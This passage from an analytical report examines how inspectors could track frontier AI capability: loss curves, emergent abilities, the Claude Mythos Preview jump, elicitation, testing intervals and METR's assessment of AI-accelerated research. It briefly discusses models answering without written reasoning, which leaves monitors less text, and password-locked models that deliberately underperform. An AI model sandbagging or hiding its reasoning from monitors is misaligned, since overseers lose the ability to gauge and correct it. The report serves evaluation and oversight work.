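Even honestly reported losses can't be compared directly between developers. Kaplan considers the slopes of the two companies' curves comparable but not the raw numbers, because each company measures loss on its own code. Each also has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers the average loss per token. Comparing the raw numbers would therefore make Anthropic's models look much closer to a shared limit than they were.

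Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text. A byte is a unit of computer storage that holds one letter of plain English.

| | Tokens in the text | Loss per token | Total loss | Loss per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 250 | 0.80 | 200 | 0.200 |
| Model B | 320 | 0.66 | 211 | 0.211 |

Model A predicted the text slightly better, even though Model B has a much lower loss per token. Model B's tokenizer cuts the text into smaller pieces, and the end of a word is often easy to guess from its beginning, so many of the extra tokens add very little to the total loss. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes removes this effect, because the text has the same number of bytes for every model.

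The problem can also arise within one company. Don't Worry About the Vase warns that OpenAI's curve may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produced 3% fewer tokens from the same code, an equally good model's loss per token would be about 0.027 higher, which is more than a year's progress on the old trend. This could have hidden a real improvement between the two models. Correcting for the tokenizer change would make the trend before 2026 steeper and the bend less dramatic.

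Loss per byte is comparable across models only if they are all tested on the same text and none of them was trained on it. Ivanov's method shows that this is practical, at least for models with public weights. It used losses that don't depend on the tokenizer and text newer than any model's training data. An inspectorate could do the same for unreleased models, but it would need access to the versions from before post-training, which changes a model's probabilities and makes them a poor guide to the original loss. It would also have to collect new text as developers trained on the old, and run older models on each new collection so that results stayed comparable over time. Newer text may also be easier to predict because AI models wrote some of it.

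### Which loss corresponds to which ability

The most important unknown is the loss at which a particular ability will appear, and even a perfect measurement of loss would not reveal it. When OpenAI released its curve, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on it. OpenAI could associate a loss of 0.76 with groundbreaking mathematics only after a model with that loss had done the mathematics. Its range of 0.68 to 0.70 comes from extending the recent trend, and no known theory connects those numbers to any specific skill.

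Pretraining loss can obscure important new abilities because it is an average over all tokens, and it is dominated by routine ones, such as a closing bracket or the second half of a common word. Suppose a difficult step in an argument occurs once in 10,000 tokens, and a model's probability of getting it right rises from 1% to 50%. The loss on each such token falls by 3.9, so the average falls by about 0.0004. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI's loss falls by that much in a day. An ability that mattered enormously to a treaty could lower the loss by only this much, while better guesses about the layout of code could lower it far more.

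Evaluators could record what models can do at each loss by taking checkpoints at regular intervals, giving each the same post-training, and running the full set of tests. This would help them notice when a new run reached a loss lower than any in the record. But they would have to keep revising the record, because better post-training keeps adding ability at the same loss. The record would also have no entry for superhuman general capability until a developer had built such a system.

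The curve therefore shows how fast the loss is falling, but not how far it is from the forbidden level. An inspector could estimate that, at the 2026 rate, a developer will reduce its loss by another 0.05 in about four months, without knowing whether the forbidden level lies at 0.72 or 0.60, or whether it depends mostly on post-training and does not correspond to any fixed loss. Past experience would be a poor guide to where the level lies if important abilities can appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly.

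## Sudden gains between checkpoints

Pretraining loss usually falls smoothly, but a particular ability can go from absent to reliable while the loss drops only slightly. An evaluator who tests a model every few weeks might find nothing unusual in one checkpoint and a dangerous ability in the next. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether such leaps are real or come from how people score the tests.

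### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero while training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose in a similar way at about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

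Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the sudden gains came from all-or-nothing scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one of which gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting the number of wrong tokens, the sudden gain became a steady improvement. They also wrote more test questions and found that the smaller models had been scoring slightly above zero.

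The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress. But Schaeffer and colleagues didn't show that every sudden gain disappears under a score that gives partial credit, and an evaluator can't always choose such a score.

### Why smooth progress can still be sudden for safety

Suppose a task has 50 steps, the model succeeds at each with probability *p*, and any failure ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the model completes the whole task with probability *p*<sup>50</sup>. It has a 50% chance of success on a task with ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps.

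| Success per step | All 50 steps succeed | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 14 |
| 98% | 36.4% | 34 |
| 99% | 60.5% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 693 |

Between the first row and the fourth, success per step rises by only nine percentage points, while success on the whole task rises from 0.5% to about 60%. An evaluator could accurately report either modest progress, by scoring the steps, or the appearance of a new ability, by scoring the finished task.

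For safety, whether a model can finish a task usually matters more than how much of it the model can do. An attacker who must complete 50 steps to take over a computer network gains little from a model that manages 45 of them. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation of the leap therefore doesn't make it less concerning, because the harm depends on whether the model completes the whole task.

Measuring success on single steps can help evaluators anticipate a sudden gain. If a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, 100 attempts at the whole task have about a 60% chance of producing no success at all, and the evaluator would probably record that the model can't do it. A thousand attempts at single steps would give an estimate within about two percentage points of the true 90%. The evaluator could then calculate the success rate on the whole task if the per-step rate rose to 95% or 99%.

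The calculation can mislead because the steps in a real task aren't independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's accuracy per step falls as a task goes on, partly because the text it is working from contains its own earlier mistakes. This makes long tasks harder than the table implies. Models that reason before answering had much less of this problem, so a change in training can greatly reduce it.

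A model can also recover from its mistakes. If a model that fails 10% of its steps learns to notice and fix nine out of ten failures, its effective success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%. It would move from the first row of the table to the fourth even if its first attempts were no better. An evaluator who had tested only first attempts at single steps would have had no warning of this gain.

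A single weak step can hide an ability too. A model that succeeds 99.9% of the time at each of the first 49 steps of a task, but 1% of the time at the last, completes the task about 1% of the time. If its success rate on the last step rises to 90%, it completes the task about 86% of the time. The average success rate across all the steps hardly changes, so evaluators should also report the rates for the weakest steps.

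### Predicting when an ability will appear

Attempts to forecast particular abilities have had mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how task performance changes with scale and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. A developer who can forecast pretraining loss accurately may therefore still be unable to forecast what the model will be able to do.

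Fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on a chosen kind of task, can give some warning of a sudden gain. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models that still scored no better than chance on a task. The ability then appeared in weaker models than it would have without fine-tuning, and the researchers could sometimes use this to predict when it would appear in models trained with up to four times more compute. An inspectorate could fine-tune copies of a checkpoint in the same way, but it would have to know which ability to look for.

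Two runs of the same training recipe may also turn out differently. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the starting weights. On some tasks the results formed two clusters, one of runs that had learned a general rule and another of runs that hadn't. The share of successful runs changed gradually as the models grew, even though performance could jump suddenly in a series with only one run at each size.

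Frontier developers can't afford to train each large model dozens of times, so they see only one draw from this distribution. Suppose the chance that a run acquires some ability is 20% at one size and 60% at the next. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 48% chance (0.8 × 0.6) of finding the ability missing from the smaller model and present in the larger one. The experiments used small models and simple tasks, so nobody knows how large the effect is at the frontier. Still, a harmless result from one run doesn't prove that a rerun of the same recipe would be harmless.

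### The Claude Mythos Preview jump

Anthropic's internal capability index, the AECI, rose almost linearly until April 7, 2026, when the company announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a "striking leap" in many benchmark scores. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, estimates from the company's chart that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February and Mythos Preview about 161 two months later. At the earlier rate, an eight-point gain would have taken about six months.

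Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up depended on which model it treated as the start of the faster trend. If the trend began with Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it began with Opus 4.6, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28.

Nine days after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which was almost exactly on the earlier trend. Its system card put Opus 4.7 about 1.0 point above that trend and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above it. The fitted trend rose 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of it. On May 28, Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 had not passed Mythos Preview either.

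Measurement error could account for part of the jump. According to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, Anthropic stressed that the result was sensitive to the choice of benchmarks, and that few unsaturated ones were left to base the estimate on. The earlier objection about unequal points also applies, and *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises it against any claim of a big leap. But Opus 4.7 was measured on the same index at nearly the same time and fell on the line, so a sudden fault in the index is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

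Model size is a better explanation for the jump. Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models larger than Opus, and *Opus 4.7 Part 1* attributes the model's position above the trend to its ability to use the extra size. This would explain why the next two Opus models didn't share the gain. It also suggests that later models of the same size wouldn't repeat the jump.

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and said it had interviewed the people involved to rule out significant help from AI. Outsiders can't check this because the company kept the details confidential. This explanation is compatible with the one about model size, since a larger model may need new methods before it trains well.

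Training compute would have been a poor warning. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed at the time that training Mythos had taken about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Anthropic's December disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If Mythos Preview was one of them, Greenblatt's guess was more than ten times too high.

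Later data suggest that the jump was also part of a faster trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's progress using internal evidence, most of which Anthropic then redacted. It found, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), that capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. The cause is in dispute. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning reached Anthropic about a year after it reached OpenAI, and doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic as it had at OpenAI.

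Among the released models, Claude Fable 5 scored 169.9 on the AECI in June and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 in September, a rate of roughly 30 points a year. This is about twice the old slope but less than half the slope of 67 at Mythos Preview. A larger model therefore probably produced a one-time step while the underlying pace was also rising. An evaluator in April could not have separated the two, and would have missed a real acceleration by treating Mythos Preview as a fluke or predicted far too high a score for the end of the year by extending its slope.

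### Answers without written reasoning

In September forecasters underestimated a different ability, solving hard problems without writing out any reasoning. Reasoning models usually write out their thinking before they answer, and developers monitor that text for signs of misbehaviour. A model that can solve a hard problem without doing so leaves less text for developers to monitor and for evaluators who judge ability from transcripts.

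Researchers measure this ability with a version of the time horizon that requires the model to answer immediately. *Think Fast* (2026) used data up to April to predict that the 50% horizon without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. It put GPT-5.5 at 3 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's new model in September and put its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute had already estimated 30 minutes using only mathematics. GPT-6 Astra had passed the 7 minutes forecast for 2028 more than a year early and was already near the 30 minutes forecast for 2030.

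The improvement was very uneven:

| Test, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | 1% | 55% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Logic-grid puzzles | 3% | 35% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

The median gain across all 37 benchmarks was 12 percentage points. Someone who tracked only the median would have missed the sudden jump on tasks that require multi-step reasoning.

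The horizon is much less certain than these scores. GPT-6 Astra got at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and the suite had too few long tasks for it to fail. The ordinary calculation gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that take people between two and 96 hours, and assumed the model would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. With different numbers of added benchmarks and different task lengths, the median ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

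It is reasonable to assume that the model would fail a four-day task if it had to answer at once, but the number of imaginary benchmarks is arbitrary. Leaving out the saturated benchmarks instead gave a horizon of about 9 minutes. On the 16 benchmarks for which a horizon could be estimated separately, the median was only 2 to 3 minutes. This is close to GPT-5.5's overall figure, but the comparison is unfair to GPT-6 Astra because it leaves out the tests on which the model did best.

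The researchers also gave GPT-6 Astra a different prompt, which told it to work from immediate recall and put the answer first. They think this made little difference to the analysis. Better prompting could explain part of the gain, but it could hardly account for the whole rise from 1% to 55%. The forecast was wrong about the timing, and an inspectorate that had planned its monitoring around 2028 would have had to rewrite the plan in 2026.

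### Why an unfinished checkpoint understates the finished system

A mid-training checkpoint lacks several things that the finished system will have, the largest of which is usually post-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the 22-point AECI gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. At the index's old rate of about 15.7 points a year, 22 points would take about 17 months.

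A developer may also connect the finished model to tools. A model that can run its own code can catch errors it would otherwise pass on to the next step, and the 50-step example shows how much that can matter.

The third addition is more computation per answer. A reasoning model can use it to write a longer chain of thought, or to make many attempts and choose the best one. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's benchmark results to compare this with further training. A developer typically needed 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more computation per answer. Ord concluded that most further gains from reinforcement learning would come from longer reasoning, and so would raise the cost of each answer.

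His estimate comes from early reasoning models, and newer training methods may be more efficient. But if it is even roughly right, much of a system's ability depends on how much its owner spends after training. A test with a small budget would then miss abilities that a government or a large company could afford to use. Evaluators can run the same tasks at several budgets and check whether the success rate is still rising at the highest one. If it is, the score understates the system's ability, and they should report this with the result.

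### What elicitation adds

A good evaluator does a lot of elicitation before the scored test begins. METR first tries the model on a small set of practice tasks. Its staff look for failures unrelated to ability, such as a misread tool instruction, and choose the software that lets the model work best. They then run the model on a separate set of scored tasks, so that they don't tune the setup to the test. Afterwards they check whether the model had a large enough token budget to finish.

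*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques such as better prompting, tool use and fine-tuning. It estimated that most of them improved results on relevant tasks as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Most cost less than 1% as much as the original training run. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a fivefold gain equals about a year and a half of such improvement.

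Those estimates come from older models and favourable tasks, and developers now include many of the same techniques in ordinary post-training, so the estimates should not be added mechanically to a new model's score. But large gains are still possible. A better harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from about 13% to 95%, as described earlier. Even in the test of answers without written reasoning, adding a meaningless count from 1 to 500 to the question raised GPT-6 Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points, presumably because the extra tokens gave it more computation before it had to answer.

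Fine-tuning also helps when a model performs below its ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations of a task often recovered the hidden ability without the password. Evaluators therefore need permission to fine-tune copies of a checkpoint as well as prompt it. But the locked models weren't trying to resist fine-tuning, and a capable system that deliberately underperformed might be harder to unlock.

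To estimate how much it is likely to miss, an inspectorate can compare the scores that old checkpoints received during training with the best scores anyone later obtained from the finished models. The typical difference is a starting point for the margin that an alarm has to include.

### What companies and the EU require

Early company frameworks set numerical intervals for testing using effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra computation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2023) called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) required them after every fourfold increase, including during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and after every three months of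 fine-tuning progress.

These multiples leave long gaps between required tests late in a run. Suppose a run lasts four months at a steady speed and a test takes place just after a quarter of the compute has been used. Compute would not quadruple from that point before the run ended, so almost three months could pass without another required test. The longest gap at the end is about two months with a rule based on doubling, and about three months and ten days with one based on sixfold increases. Reinforcement learning can also add a great deal of ability without multiplying total compute, which is why the three-month rules were needed.

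Later revisions of company frameworks rely less on compute. OpenAI's 2025 framework ties testing mainly to deployments, including some internal ones, and Anthropic's February 2026 revision introduced risk reports every three to six months. Each company still chooses its own schedule. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says these frameworks set out how and when developers will assess dangerous capabilities and how the results affect decisions.

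Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promise to assess serious risks throughout a model's life. They must do a full assessment before the model goes on the market, and run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points they define themselves. These can be based on factors such as time, training compute or stage of development. Companies must justify their trigger points, but the code sets no maximum interval between tests, so a signatory could comply with tests too far apart for a treaty on superintelligence.

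Testing at release is certainly too late. The AECI scores that Anthropic published in December include three models it had not released:

| Model | AECI |
|---|---|
| Internal model, August 2026 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 186.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, the best released model | 179.4 |

In November the best internal model was 6.9 points ahead of the best released one, or about five months of progress on the old trend. An inspector who waited for public releases would have been judging a system well behind the one Anthropic was already using internally.

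### How the interval limits what evaluators can miss

A METR evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. Its roughly 1,000 attempts could in theory be finished in a day, but the software breaks, some tasks need repairs, and people have to review attempts in which the model may have cheated.

Suppose evaluators copy a checkpoint every *T* weeks and need *E* weeks to produce a result. Just before the next result arrives, their latest one describes a model that is *T* + *E* weeks old. If capability rises by at most *r* points a year, the gain they haven't seen is at most

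*r* × (*T* + *E*) / 52.

Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year gives a baseline for *r*. For Anthropic, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's estimate of the recent speed-up as about twofold, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. With two weeks per evaluation, the largest unseen gains are:

| Time between tests | 14 points a year | Twice as fast | Three times as fast |
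|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 4 weeks | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 13 weeks | 4.0 | 8.1 | 12.1 |
| 26 weeks | 7.5 | 15.1 | 22.6 |

Anthropic's best internal model gained 10.5 AECI points between August and November, so a quarterly testing schedule could have missed that entire gain. Testing monthly instead removes most of this risk. After that, evaluation time becomes the larger part of the delay in detecting a gain. Even if evaluators took a new checkpoint every day, a two-week evaluation would leave them two weeks behind.

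The bound is only as reliable as the assumed maximum rate, and these rates describe progress between successive frontier models. Capability can rise much faster within one run, because a new model starts with no capability and may surpass every existing model within months. It can rise faster still during post-training. An inspectorate should therefore estimate *r* from checkpoints of earlier runs, separately for each stage of training, and test most often where the gains were fastest.

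Testing checkpoints frequently can also show that a seemingly sudden gain was gradual. Mythos Preview looked like a leap because outsiders compared two finished models. Tests during its training might have shown it gradually overtaking Opus 4.6, weeks before the announcement. Frequent tests would still miss a leap that happens within a few days of training, or one that appears only when someone finds a better way to use the finished model.

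Evaluators could run quick automated tests every few days, without human review, covering single steps, weak points and a few complete tasks. They would run a full evaluation after an unexpected rise in scores, a new stage of reinforcement learning, a new set of tools or a drop in loss well below the developer's forecast. Quick tests will produce false alarms and miss some abilities, so evaluators would also have to run full evaluations at fixed intervals.

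The developer could pause training during each full evaluation so that the model doesn't improve while evaluators work. A two-week pause after every four weeks of training would leave the run idle for a third of the time. Pausing only when a quick test gives a suspicious result would leave it idle for much less time. In either case, the developer could use the chips for other work during the pause.

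Outside evaluators also need to be in place before the alarm sounds, because the one to two weeks METR takes for an evaluation include setting up access to an unreleased model. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested waiting some days after a frontier model finishes training before using it in capabilities research, according to 机器之心. A few days would be enough for quick tests, but a full evaluation at METR's current speed would take at least a week or two.

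## Faster AI research as an indirect sign

Evaluators can also judge a company's AI systems by how much they speed up the company's own AI research. If a system helps its developers produce better models sooner, that is evidence of its ability, even when no test is hard enough to measure it directly. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in August that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate, and that it was less confident in its estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research.

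Faster AI research is only indirect evidence of a system's general capability, because the pace also depends on how many researchers and chips a company has and on whether someone has found a good new method. AI research is also just one field, and a system could be excellent at it without being any good at medicine or law.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic gives a precise version of this sign in the edition of its policy that took effect on July 8, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It considers AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. The acceleration has to meet two conditions:

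- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.
- It is plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or higher general productivity, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

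Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year training compute grows threefold and better methods make it three times as effective, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a company that achieved that in one year would have doubled its rate. Anthropic warns that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, since doubling an input doesn't necessarily double progress.

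Anthropic would look for a faster rise in the AECI, its internal capability index. If the normal rate is 15 points a year, the threshold is 30 points a year. But three months after the pace doubled, the newest model would be less than four points above the old trend, and the error in a single model's score is about that large. The change would take six months to a year to become clear. Because the condition includes "or expect", Anthropic could act earlier on a forecast. The company also says that adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure may be sensible.

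### The staff survey and the August report

Before this, Anthropic relied mainly on asking its staff. Its February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from automating research, and the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

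The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "<50%", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Five of the 16 initially chose a higher option. Anthropic then asked only those five to clarify their answers, which could only push the result towards lower risk. One of the five never gave a direct answer, and METR found that Anthropic had counted this as a no. The question also appeared under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see" soon, which may have influenced the answers.

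METR's objection to the argument as a whole matters more for an alarm. Anthropic had tried to show that its model couldn't fully automate research, but AI could greatly speed up progress well before that point. For example, it might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests. It recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. It also suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs, which might give earlier warning.

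In the public version of its August report, Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall speedup of more than twofold seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

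METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, so the public learned of the possible crossing just over 16 weeks after July 15.

### METR's assessment of November 2026

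The review came out of a larger investigation that METR published the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR didn't ask to test the unreleased models itself, so the assessment relies on Anthropic's measurements of them.

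METR compared the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

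The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. This is the problem described earlier, that a point may not represent the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. If the true value were 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain.

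METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later speed-up. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make the combined figure a worse guide to Anthropic's real progress.

Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time step and that the underlying pace hadn't changed. The unreleased models continued the steeper trend. METR dated each unreleased model by the day it became available to most employees, which put it on the same timeline as the public ones.

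Judging how much of the acceleration AI caused was harder. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. METR thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%. If that share applies to the extra progress in the main estimate, then without AI's contribution Anthropic would still have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the figure. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

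Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic says it did so to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check.

The published figures make it likely that Anthropic's progress sped up, but they don't establish that its pace doubled. To accept that, readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see. Most of the METR team concluded that the pace had roughly doubled. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That is some reason to think METR's conclusion wasn't just a product of its expectations.

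### The measures Anthropic proposed in September

Outsiders could learn more about a speed-up from two of the company-level measures that Anthropic proposed: the share of AI research that AI does and how a company divides its compute.

Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This share doesn't translate directly into a speed-up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because experiments still have to wait for chips. The share also depends on how the company divides its work into tasks and decides who led each one.

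The measure is more useful for following a trend. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Such an extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones, but the last ones may well be the hardest.

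The figures on compute could help an inspectorate work out why a company's models are improving faster. If the company's chips and staff were still growing at the same rate as before, AI assistance would become a more likely explanation. The company might also have found an unusually good method, so the inspectorate would still have to interview researchers, as METR did.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold gain in labour

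Cotra argues in three steps that to double a company's overall progress, AI must speed up its researchers much more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

The first step is to separate better methods from more chips. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and its "compute multipliers", the improvements that get more from the same compute. AI research speeds up only the multipliers. In the earlier example, a normal year's ninefold gain comes from threefold growth in each. Doubling the pace requires an 81-fold gain, so if compute still grows threefold, the multipliers must grow 27-fold, which is three normal years of better methods in one year. If methods normally improve sixfold a year instead, doubling the pace requires about 2.6 normal years of better methods. Cotra estimates 2.5 to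 3 years, widened to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

The second step separates labour from experiments. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so faster work alone doesn't produce proportionally faster discoveries. Cotra uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, and assumes that both inputs matter equally:

pace of discovery = (experiment compute)<sup>½</sup> × (labour)<sup>½</sup>.

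If experiment compute keeps to its previous trend, the range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9, because doubling the pace requires four times the labour and tripling it requires nine times.

The third step allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Researchers who move faster also use up the easy improvements faster, so they need more and more labour to maintain the new pace. Cotra puts the gain in labour after several months of faster progress at perhaps tenfold, but calls the figure very uncertain.

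The first two steps are very sensitive to the starting estimate. The table applies them to METR's range, assuming that compute and methods normally contribute equally and that AI caused the whole speed-up.

| Overall pace | Pace of better methods | Labour gain if labour counts for half | Labour gain if labour counts for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 4.4 |
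| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 | 9.4 |

So the published range of 1.1 to 2.9 is compatible with almost no gain in labour or with a gain of more than twentyfold. If labour counts for less than half, the required gains are even larger.

Cotra compares a tenfold gain to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Having ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because they would get in each other's way. For a tenfold gain, AI would have to take over or speed up nearly everything researchers do, since any part of the job that still took more than a tenth of the original working time would rule it out. If the estimate is right, it is strong evidence of ability across the whole of AI research.

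This is hard to reconcile with METR's tests of research judgement, where recent models did worse than people. Judgement may take up only a small part of researchers' time, or cheap experiments may partly replace it. The tenfold figure may also be too high. Knowing how researchers now spend their time could help an evaluator decide between these explanations.

Cotra thinks Anthropic's threshold already looks crossed. The same week, Anthropic wrote in the registration document for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

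### Why self-reported speed-ups are weak evidence

Cotra notes that the tenfold estimate is close to what Anthropic's staff say about themselves. In Slack polls in October, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, since staff voted with emoji reactions. The agreement doesn't add much confidence, because the tenfold estimate is so uncertain and the polls were so informal.

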